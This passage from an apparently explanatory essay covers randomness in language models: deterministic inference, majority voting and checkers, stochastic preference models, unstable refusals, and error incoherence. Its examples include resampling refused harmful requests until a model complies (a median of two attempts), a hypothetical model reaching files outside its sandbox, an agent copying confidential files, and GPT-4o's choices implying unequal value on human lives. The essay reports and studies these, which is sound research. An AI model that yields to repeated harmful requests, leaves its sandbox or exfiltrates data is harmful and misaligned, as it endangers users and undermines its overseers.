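Thinking Machines instead rewrote the three operations whose order of addition depended on the batch, which were matrix multiplication, normalisation (a rescaling step) and attention (which combines information from earlier tokens). The new versions add the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of batch size. They are slower because a chip with few requests normally splits each long sum among many cores to keep them busy, and the new versions can't adjust that split to suit the batch.

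The researchers measured the slowdown with 1,000 requests to a model with 8 billion parameters on one graphics chip. The ordinary program took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with faster attention took 42, about 62% longer than the ordinary program. Later that month the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, built on this work and reported an average slowdown of 34%. These figures depend on the model, the chip and the length of the texts, and the gap between them suggests that better engineering can reduce the slowdown.

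Whether removing the noise is worthwhile depends on the use. A user who wants a recipe gains almost nothing from getting exactly the same text as someone else, while an engineer investigating a harmful action may need to recreate the run that led to it. Thinking Machines also found a benefit in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores for its own outputs. The program that generates the text and the program that trains the model usually calculate slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, which can make training unstable. When the researchers made the two calculations identical, training stayed stable without the usual correction.

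### Why a repeatable run may still be unpredictable

Fixing an agent's seed achieves less than derandomisation in complexity theory, which runs the algorithm with every seed of a generator and takes the majority answer, which is right for every input. A program with a single fixed seed may give the same wrong answer to an input every time, so fixing the seed can turn variance into bias. If the program errs on a third of the random strings for each input, a fixed string will be wrong on a third of the inputs on average.

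Hydari and Iqbal make a similar distinction for language-model agents. A fixed seed makes a run repeatable, but it doesn't make the agent predictable, because a small change of wording can still change what it does. In their customer-support example, the system at temperature 1 looks up the order with probability 0.637 and escalates the case with probability 0.202. A program can make this choice by drawing a number between 0 and 1. It looks up the order if the number is below 0.637 and escalates if it is between 0.637 and 0.839. If the seed always gives 0.63, the system looks up the order every time, but a rewording that lowered the look-up probability below 0.63 would change its choice.

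Now a customer phrases the same request slightly differently, and the score for looking up the order falls from 2.5 to 2.4. The probability of a lookup drops to 0.614, so a draw of 0.63 makes the system escalate the case every time it receives that wording. If the new wording also changes how many tokens the model writes before the choice, the system will use a different number from the seed's sequence, and the result could change even if the scores did not.

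Greedy decoding removes random sampling, but rewording a request can still change the output by changing which of two nearly tied tokens has the higher score. Developers can replay any past conversation exactly, but to learn how the system will respond to the next customer, they have to test many wordings of the same request.

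## Whether repeated runs can restore reliability

A developer who fixes the seed keeps whatever mistakes that seed produces. The developer can instead keep the random draws and take a majority vote over several runs, calculating how many runs are needed to reduce the error to a given level.

Suppose there are two possible answers and each run is independently right with probability p, which is above one half. Let q = 1 − p, and let W be the number of wrong answers in n runs. The vote can go wrong only if W is at least n/2. In that case exp(λ(W − n/2)) is at least 1 for any positive λ, so the average of this quantity is at least the probability of a wrong vote. Because the runs are independent, the average is a product of n identical factors:

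probability of a wrong vote ≤ (q e^(λ/2) + p e^(−λ/2))ⁿ

The bound is lowest when e^λ = p/q, which makes each factor 2√(pq). If m = p − ½ is the margin over an even chance, then 4pq = 1 − 4m². Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), this gives:

probability of a wrong vote ≤ (1 − 4m²)^(n/2) ≤ e^(−2m²n)

The last expression is Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in a more general form in 1963. The error falls exponentially with the number of runs, but the exponent depends on the square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the number of runs needed for the same error. The table shows how many runs bring the error below one in a million.

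| Chance that one run is right | Runs that Hoeffding's inequality guarantees are enough | Runs actually needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 69,078 | about 56,500 |
| 55% | 2,764 | about 2,250 |
| 60% | 691 | about 550 |
| 70% | 173 | about 130 |
| 80% | 77 | 51 |
| 90% | 44 | 23 |

If a run is right less than half the time, voting makes the answer less reliable. With p = 0.4, the majority of the same 691 votes would almost always be wrong.

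### Votes settle on the most common answer

A language model's probability of answering correctly is close to 1 on some questions and close to 0 on others, and all its runs on a question share the same weights and prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *When More Sampling Hurts* that as the number of runs grows, the share giving each answer approaches the model's probability of giving it. A vote among the runs therefore settles on the model's most common answer, which reduces random variation but doesn't correct the error when that answer is wrong.

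Suppose a model's most common answer is wrong on 10% of questions, the hard ones, and the model answers the other 90% correctly 80% of the time. The table shows the error rate over all questions when the model's answers are put to a vote across repeated runs, first if the model always gives the same wrong answer to each hard question, and then if it answers the hard questions correctly 40% of the time.

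| Votes | Error if hard questions are never right | Error if hard questions are right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 24% |
| 5 | 15.2% | 12.0% |
| 17 | 10.2% | 8.2% |
| 101 | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| 1,001 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

If the model never gets the hard questions right, no number of votes brings the error below 10%. If it sometimes does, a small number of votes will occasionally produce a right answer by chance, so the error falls to 8.2% at 17 votes and then rises back to 10%. Adding votes beyond 17 makes the system more consistent but less accurate.

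Bay and Yearick found this ceiling in published records of repeated sampling. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, solved school mathematics problems 77% of the time in single runs. With up to 10,000 runs per problem, at least one run was right on almost every problem, but the vote's accuracy levelled off at 87%. On harder competition problems, the even smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct improved from about 27% in single runs to 45% with a vote over 64 runs. Voting over 256 runs added little more, although at least one of the 256 answers was right on 88% of the problems.

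The right answer can win a vote without a majority if the wrong answers are scattered. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was right more than half the time on only 20% of the competition problems, so more than half of the problems that voting got right were ones the model usually got wrong in a single run.

Voting works worst on questions that are too hard for the model. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy can still rise if the gains on other questions outweigh these losses.

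Bahuguna found that a model's confidence, as measured by token probabilities, doesn't help to choose between the answers it gives to the same question in repeated runs. Even when a Qwen run disagreed with the most common answer, the model typically assigned that run's answer odds of more than 700 million to one. The model assigns these odds after writing out its reasoning, which probably leaves little doubt about the next token.

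A better way of choosing among repeated answers can help only if at least one of them is right. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models answered 150 questions 16 times each. The majority vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one of the 16 answers was right in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the 16 answers included the right one only 43% of the time.

### What correlation does and doesn't limit

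Researchers often describe shared errors by a correlation ρ between runs, and convert n votes into a smaller effective number:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper about a mathematics competition for AI systems, one example equates eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 to 2.6 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of attempts can equal more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent votes.

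This formula measures how precisely the runs estimate an average, such as a model's score on a test. It does not limit the accuracy of a majority vote. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 60% on the rest. The correlation between two runs on a randomly chosen question is then 0.12, so even unlimited runs estimate the average no more precisely than about eight independent runs would. Yet a majority vote over enough runs can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero, because the right answer is the most common one on every question. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, with two possible answers and unlimited runs, the chance of a wrong majority vote is the chance of meeting a situation in which a single run is right less than half the time.

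Bay and Yearick compared separate sessions with the same model and found a correlation of about 0.0007 between runs on a given problem. The runs were practically independent, but on many problems the model's most likely answer was wrong.

Attempts to get round this by changing the voters have had mixed results. In *Model Capability Dominates*, giving each voter a different reasoning strategy didn't help. Using different models may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or basic design. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models. On questions that several models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of all 15 got 84.3% of questions right, while the best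 single model got 90.5%. Some of that gap may come from giving the weakest models as many votes as the best one.

### How much a checker saves

If a program can recognise a right answer, the right answer doesn't have to be the most common. It only has to turn up once. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, compared the number of samples that voting and best-of-n need. Let Δ be the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the most likely wrong one, and let δ be the chance of failure that the user will accept. They proved that these numbers are enough:

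majority vote: n ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / Δ²

best-of-n with a perfect checker: n ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / Δ

Suppose that on each run the right answer is more likely than the next most likely answer by a margin of Δ. In a vote over n runs, the right answer leads by about nΔ votes, while chance moves the lead by about √n, so the lead exceeds the noise only once n is larger than about 1/Δ². With a checker that can recognize the right answer, about 1/Δ runs should be enough, because the right answer has a probability of at least Δ on each run. Huang and colleagues proved that neither method can do much better in the worst case.

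For a gap of 0.05 and a 1% chance of failure, the formulas give 3,685 votes or 185 checked samples. The ratio can be larger. If the right answer has a probability of 30%, the most likely wrong one 25%, and the rest are scattered, a vote needs about 1,200 samples and a checker needs 13. If the right answer stays at 30% but a wrong answer is more likely, voting fails altogether, while the checker still needs 13 samples.

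### Checkers that accept wrong answers

Most checkers make mistakes. Programmers usually check code by running a set of tests, and faulty code can pass them. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that such errors cap the benefit of trying again until something passes. If each attempt at a task is right with probability p, and the checker accepts every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones, then:

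chance that an accepted answer is right = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a weak model is right in 20% of its attempts, and a test passes every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. Then 71% of the answers that pass are right. More attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but they don't make a passing answer more likely to be right. So even with unlimited attempts, the weak model can't match a stronger one that is right 80% of the time in a single run.

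Stroebl and colleagues tested this on short programming tasks that have a basic set of tests and a much more thorough one. They accepted programs that passed the basic tests, then used the thorough tests to find out which of those programs worked. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the thorough tests more often, and several models could not have matched a single run of GPT-4o with any number of attempts.

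They also found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 50% chance of success per attempt, and half are hard, with a 1% chance, and the checker accepts 5% of wrong programs. An accepted program is right 95% of the time on an easy task but only 17% of the time on a hard one. After five attempts, nearly all the easy tasks have an accepted program, so most programs accepted later are faulty solutions to hard tasks. If an accepted faulty program does as much harm as a working one does good, the developer should stop by then.

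These models are old, and better models and tests have since changed the ceiling, but the formula still applies to any checker that accepts wrong answers. Bay and Yearick find that best-of-n with a learned scoring model falls between the ceiling for voting and the ceiling for a perfect checker, and where it falls depends on how well the scoring model ranks answers. Selecting by an imperfect score is also a safety risk, because best-of-n can make a rare harmful output up to n times as likely. Stroebl and colleagues make an exception for formal proofs, since a proof checker accepts only valid ones.

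### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking success of voting so far. The experiment used voting with a small language model to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, so even one error per thousand moves would ruin an attempt without error correction.

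Their system gives each move to a separate call to the model:

1. Give the model the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and ask for the next move and the position after it.
2. Discard the answer if it is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens.
3. Repeat until one answer has k more votes than any other.
4. Make that move and start the next call from the new position.

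The chance that the right move wins follows from a symmetry. Assume there is only one wrong alternative, which is the worst case. Any sequence of votes that puts the right move k ahead has a mirror image, with every vote reversed, that puts the wrong move k ahead. The first sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. The same ratio holds for every such pair, so:

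chance that the wrong move wins = 1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))ᵏ)

GPT-4.1 mini got 0.22% of single moves wrong in a preliminary test. The table applies the formula to that rate.

| Lead needed (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of no error in the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 455 | practically none |
| 2 | about 1 in 206,000 | 0.6% |
| 3 | about 1 in 93 million | 98.9% |
| 4 | about 1 in 42 billion | 99.998% |

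With a required lead of k = 3 votes, the system made every move correctly. Each step takes about k / (2p − 1) votes on average, where p is the probability that a vote is correct. Here that is just over three, because the model's votes nearly always agree. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of calls for s steps grows as s ln s.

The best model for the job was not the most accurate or the one with the lowest price per token. The estimates in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* are for a 95% chance of finishing without an error:

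| Model | Wrong moves | Lead needed | Estimated price of the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | $71,200 |

GPT-4.1 nano cost a quarter as much per token as GPT-4.1 mini, but it was right only slightly more than half the time, so it needed many more repeated runs and was twelve times as expensive overall. Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini over gpt-oss-20B because its hosting service was more dependable.

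The method needs a task that splits into small steps. In this puzzle, the position and the previous move are all the model needs to choose the next move, and each step has one right answer, so a program can count identical votes. If each call made 1,000 moves before a vote, two calls would rarely agree on all of them. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the task would then take about six times as much computation, or more than two billion times as much with 10,000 moves per call.

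Voting also needs errors that seldom fall on the same step. Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 random steps and found none that it got wrong both times. At an error rate of 0.22%, each run would have about 22 errors, and all of them would have recurred if the same steps always failed. In the full task, however, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independence would predict. Discarding long and badly formatted answers removed some of these double errors.

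One step still took 18 votes. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues published for that step, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. If the model had made that mistake more often than it answered correctly, more votes would only have confirmed the mistake, and one such step would have made the whole task fail.

Every prompt also contained a strategy that solves the puzzle, which a few lines of ordinary code could carry out. The experiment shows that a model can carry out a very long plan, but it didn't test whether a model can make one. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an account by Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, names idea generation and planning as the next step.

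### Less regular tasks

The method failed on a slightly less regular puzzle. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested it on Checkers Jumping, in which n red and n blue pieces on a line swap sides by sliding and jumping. The puzzle needs far fewer moves than the Towers of Hanoi: 195 for n = 13. They again gave the model the strategy, asked for one move per call, and sampled answers until one led by three votes. The table shows how often each method solved the puzzle.

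| Model | n | Single steps | Single steps with voting | Pushkin and Abbé's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |

The models made almost no errors on most steps but were wrong more than half the time on a few. For example, when o4-mini had to write out a long row of red pieces, it tended to leave one out. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle for n = 14 and n = 16 but never for n = 15, so the outcome depended on whether the puzzle contained a step that the model usually got wrong.

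Pushkin and Abbé's remedy takes several votes on each step and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they don't, the model plans eight moves ahead from the current position and from the one before it, and the system votes on what those plans imply for the current step. The model often gets a step right as part of a longer plan even when it gets that step wrong in isolation. For n = 13, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per puzzle with this method, compared with 1.5 million for simple voting.

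Even unanimous votes were sometimes wrong. For n = 17, GPT-5.2's votes agreed on a wrong move so often that Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of votes in the first round from 17 to 70. They then solved the puzzle 80% of the time. Different models had trouble with mostly different steps, so a mixed group of voters might do better on this puzzle than on the legal questions.

Practical tasks have fewer fixed rules, but splitting them up can still help. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) describes a system that divides up tasks on an Android phone. In three runs of 116 tasks, it solved every task at least once and 94% of them all three times. An earlier version solved 75.9% of them in both of its two runs, though with different random settings. On a second set of tasks, which was not used in development, the new version's average success rate was 7.1 percentage points higher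 than the earlier version's, a smaller gain than on the first set.

Companies also sell voting as a way to reach industrial reliability. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) calculate that five models, each with a 5% error rate, would be wrong only about 0.1% of the time when they vote, and that adding more models can reduce this to 3.4 errors per million. They work for Lyzr, which builds such systems. Their calculation assumes that the models' errors are independent. If 1% of actions mislead most of the models in the same way, the error rate stays near 1% however many vote.

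### When repetition is cheaper than one careful run

Suppose a user wants an error rate below one in 1,000. They can either pay for one careful run that achieves it or repeat a cheaper, noisier run until one answer is k votes ahead. If there are again two possible answers, the formula from the million-step experiment gives the average number of cheap runs needed.

| Chance that a cheap run is right | Lead needed | Average number of runs |
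|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 4 | 5 |
| 80% | 5 | 8 |
| 60% | 18 | 90 |
| 55% | 35 | about 350 |

Voting therefore takes less computation if the careful run needs more than five times as much as a run that is right 90% of the time, or more than 90 times as much as one that is right 60% of the time. With a reliable checker, the 60% procedure needs fewer than two attempts on average, plus the work of checking them. If nobody can check the answer and the noisy procedure's most common answer is wrong, the careful run is better whenever the user has enough computation for it, because more votes won't correct the error.

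The percentages in the table have to hold for each question, because a model that is right 90% of the time on average may still be nearly always wrong on some questions. A user can't tell from the votes alone which questions these are, so it is worth testing the procedure first on similar questions with known answers.

Several methods reduce the total number of runs by using more on questions where they are likely to matter and fewer on the rest. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) lists systems that stop once the leading answer looks stable and others that predict how many runs a question will need. It proposes first deciding whether a question needs a vote among repeated runs.

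Voting also requires a way to tell when two answers are the same. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that when matches are unclear, extra votes can produce a confident shared error. This problem is easy to avoid when the answers are numbers or puzzle moves, but harder when they are reports or long programs. An agent must also vote before it acts. A support agent can draft five decisions on a refund and follow the most common one, but voting can't reverse a payment it has already made.

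## Whether noisy choices mean unstable values

A support agent that grants a refund on one run and refuses the same refund on the next may have the same values both times. Economists explain this with the random utility model. The agent has a fixed value for each option, but it adds a fresh random error to each value whenever it chooses, then takes the option with the higher total. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, use the model for people who choose under time pressure or can't tell two similar options apart. If the errors follow a normal distribution, then:

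probability of choosing x over y = Φ( (v(x) − v(y)) / σ )

Here v(x) is the value of x, σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose σ is 1 and the agent values a refund slightly more than store credit, clearly more than a repair, and far more than ignoring the customer.

| Alternative | Advantage of the refund | Agent chooses the refund | Two runs differ |
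|---|---|---|---|
| Store credit | 0.1 | 54% | 50% |
| Repair | 1 | 84% | 27% |
| Ignoring the customer | 3 | 99.9% | 0.3% |

An agent's values can stay fixed while its choice between a refund and store credit is nearly random. Noisy choices are therefore compatible with stable values if the agent's choices vary mostly when it values the options about equally.

Flips can also have other causes. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) describes models in which the utility function itself is random, so the agent really does want different things at different times. In *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), the noise can depend on how hard two options are to compare, so an agent might flip between two long contracts even if one is much better. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) allows for lapses,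 in which a model picks at random regardless of what the options are worth. An agent that lapses in 2% of its choices between two options takes the worse one at least 1% of the time, no matter how bad it is. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a person who has to choose between options they can't compare may pick at random and later reverse the choice.

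A single reversal can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers need many choices among the same options to see whether one ranking fits them all.

### Whether one ranking explains a model's choices

For any one prompt, a language model that answers with a single token fits the random utility model exactly. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that softmax sampling gives the same probabilities as adding random noise to each token's score and choosing the token with the highest total. To see why, suppose each token has an alarm that rings after a random time, exponentially distributed with rate exp(zᵢ / T), where zᵢ is the token's score and T is the temperature. The chance that a particular alarm rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula. The first alarm to ring also has the highest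 value of −T ln(ringing time), which equals zᵢ plus T times random noise with the same distribution for every token, so the temperature sets the size of the noise.

The model's values may still be unstable, because a different prompt can produce different scores. Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on choices between investments, such as one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%. The models ranked the investments consistently and almost never preferred one that was worse in both respects. But moving an option within the list could change its score, as could adding a third option clearly worse than one of the others. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences is not, and that this instability affects its choices only when two options are nearly tied.

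Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested a much wider range of values. They asked 23 models which outcome they preferred in pairs drawn from a list of 500. The list included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and sampled repeatedly, then fitted a random utility model in which each outcome has its own average value and amount of noise.

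Larger models' choices fitted this description better. They also contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in 25% of sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent values emerge as models grow.

However, their method can count a systematic habit as noise. If a model always answers "A", it picks each outcome half the time when the options are shown in both orders, so the fit treats it as indifferent. Such habits affected the results in *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), which had 20 models choose between tasks and then start work on the one they chose. When the tasks were Quora-style questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Without the six models that most strongly favoured one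 position, the correlation was −0.60. For professional tasks, leaving out seven such models reduced the correlation to −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample that small. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because cycles are incoherent whatever causes them.

A consistent ranking may also have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings for seven models that correctly predicted 94.4% of choices left out of the fit. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The test could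 detect better work, because judges preferred the work of models that had been urged to try hard in 76.8% of comparisons. So the models answered a certain kind of question consistently, but they didn't work harder for the outcomes they ranked highly.

### Several rankings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether one ranking plus noise is enough to predict a model's preferences. If every option has the same kind of independent noise, the choices must follow a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. Under this rule, an agent that chooses x over y 60% of the time and y over z 70% of the time must choose x over z at least 70% of the time. If the noise is normally distributed, the figure is 78%.

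Seven open-weight models broke this rule far more often than chance allows, even when Chawla and colleagues held the wording and order of the options fixed. In one set of dilemmas, a runaway car must hit one of two people. The model gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Mazeika and colleagues' version of the random utility model allows violations of the 70% rule because the amount of noise can differ between outcomes. But it can't explain a cycle like this, since the outcome with the higher average value is always chosen more than half the time.

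Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several rankings and draws one of them each time it answers. This can produce cycles even if every ranking is consistent. Suppose a support agent is equally likely to use any of these three:

- refund, then store credit, then repair
- store credit, then repair, then refund
- repair, then refund, then store credit

Suppose an agent handling complaints picks one of three rankings at random for each run, with equal probability. From best to worst, the rankings are refund, store credit, repair; store credit, repair, refund; and repair, refund, store credit. Over many runs, it will choose a refund over store credit two thirds of the time, store credit over a repair two thirds of the time, and a repair over a refund two thirds of the time. These choices form a cycle even though each ranking is consistent, a paradox that the eighteenth-century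 mathematician Condorcet described in elections. If an agent works like this, its values differ from run to run, and a customer deals with only one of its rankings.

A mixture of rankings often predicted unseen choices better than a single ranking did, most clearly on the car dilemmas and a set of questions about radioactive half-lives. Fitting the dilemma answers took one ranking for Gemma 4 31B, the equivalent of 2.6 for humans, 3.9 for gpt-oss-20b and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Figures close to five are doubtful, because the method allowed at most five rankings and reliably recovered only up to four in tests on artificial data.

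The same pattern appeared on questions of fact, so it is harder to interpret as a conflict of values. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of American cities, Denver came third in two of its inferred rankings and forty-first in the main one, though it is actually nineteenth. These rankings reflect confusion about Denver's population, and similar confusion about what an option involves could also produce reversals on moral questions. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that their data can't distinguish several rankings from a single ranking with correlated noise, and that nobody has yet looked for the inferred rankings inside the models.

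### Answers that depend on the form of the question

Some measured preferences may come mainly from how researchers ask the question. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models of the time 180 survey questions at temperature zero. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of people's average answers across countries.

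Khan and colleagues also repeated a test in which Mazeika and colleagues had calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and it again favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for every pair.

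These answers could still come from fixed values. In another model that Benavoli and colleagues describe, an agent treats two options as equal unless their values differ by more than some threshold. If the difference were small enough, the agent would report no preference when allowed to and lean slightly toward one option when forced to choose. GPT-4o may also have learned in training that "no preference" is the acceptable answer. Mazeika and colleagues expected a model to deny such preferences if asked directly. Khan and colleagues think the format largely creates the answers. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, but it makes the ten-to-one figure a poor guide to what GPT-4o would do when it could treat people equally.

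Numerical ratings have a similar problem. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one stable utility, measured in dollars, can reproduce the numbers that models give, and concludes that the judgments are not self-consistent.

Sensitivity to wording is not variation between identical runs, so more samples would only measure each contradictory answer more precisely.

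### Refusals that change between identical runs

Refusals are a practical test of stability because developers train models to decline harmful requests every time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each. Another model labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The table shows how many requests received more than one label across the five runs at the same temperature.

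| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Over all 20 runs, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label, depending on the model. These percentages also depend on the number of runs. If a model refuses a request 95% of the time, the request will receive more than one label 23% of the time over five runs and 64% of the time over twenty, although the model is equally reliable.

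The labelling model also caused some of the changes. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B had 81 requests with mixed labels. For at least nine of them, all five responses were identical, so the labelling model had given different labels to the same text.

Most of the instability was on borderline requests, as the random utility model predicts. For 89% of requests about copyrighted material, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was that unstable. The models may therefore have had a fairly stable tendency to avoid harm and flipped mainly when it was unclear whether a request was harmful.

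Stable values wouldn't make these models safe, though, because a user can repeat a refused request. Larsen calculated that the median number of attempts needed to get compliance was two, among requests that a model complied with at least once. All four models have 12 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may behave differently.

A failure rate over many different scenarios can't measure this kind of instability, because it doesn't show whether the same scenarios fail every time. Suppose a model uses files from outside its sandbox, a closed-off test environment, in 3% of scenarios when a developer runs each one once. If the same scenarios always trigger this behaviour, running each scenario ten times would still reveal it in only 3% of scenarios. If every scenario instead has a 3% chance of triggering it on each run, ten runs would reveal it at least once in about 26% of scenarios.

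### "The Hot Mess of AI"

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether advanced AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting inconsistently. They divide a model's errors into bias and variance over repeated runs of the same task, and define:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A model that makes the same mistake every time scores 0. A model whose mistakes average out completely scores 1.

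The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included answering science and general-knowledge questions, fixing real software, and answering questions about AI safety. They also trained small models to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step, as a simple case with a known goal.

Incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning, or with the number of actions it took. Harder questions need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs of the same question. On science questions and software repairs, the longer half of the runs was considerably more incoherent than the shorter half but about equally accurate. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes incoherence, since a model may reason for longer on runs where its reasoning has already gone wrong.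 When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

The effect of model size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions but about as incoherent or more so on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. In the imitation task, bias fell faster than variance as models grew, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. Averaging answers from several runs reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of runs and left the bias unchanged.

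Hägele and colleagues predict that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, they argue, researchers should focus relatively more on mistakes in the goals that training rewards.

The measurements support this prediction less strongly than they may seem to, because incoherence can rise when a model simply gets better. In the software task, each repair had to pass a set of automatic tests. If an agent passes a particular test with probability p, its error on that test is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). The incoherence is therefore:

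p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

An agent that never passes a test has an incoherence of 0, and one that passes 90% of the time has an incoherence of 0.9. Suppose an agent never passes one test and passes another 80% of the time. Its incoherence over the two tests is 0.13. If it improves enough to pass the first test half the time, its incoherence rises to 0.59, even though it makes fewer errors and its goals haven't changed.

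Bias in these tests also includes inability. An agent that always fails a test because it doesn't understand the software counts as perfectly coherent, even though it isn't pursuing a wrong goal. Variance doesn't show that an agent has no goal. If an agent always tried to copy confidential files and succeeded in half its runs, its results would have a large variance even though its goal stayed the same.

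The questions about AI safety come closer to measuring aims. Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked one question about being disconnected. But Hägele and colleagues compared open-ended answers by converting the text into lists of numbers, and two answers can differ on that measure while expressing much the same view.

Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks rewarded the right behaviour. Their most important caveat is that rewarding the wrong behaviour would create a bias, which they expect to dominate as models become more capable, because greater capability reduces the other errors but not this one. The industrial-accident prediction therefore depends on developers choosing the right objective, and the paper doesn't test whether they do. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and those of late 2026 are much more capable.

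### When noise accumulates

Hägele and colleagues observe that variance usually accumulates over a series of actions unless something corrects it. The rate depends on what the errors change.

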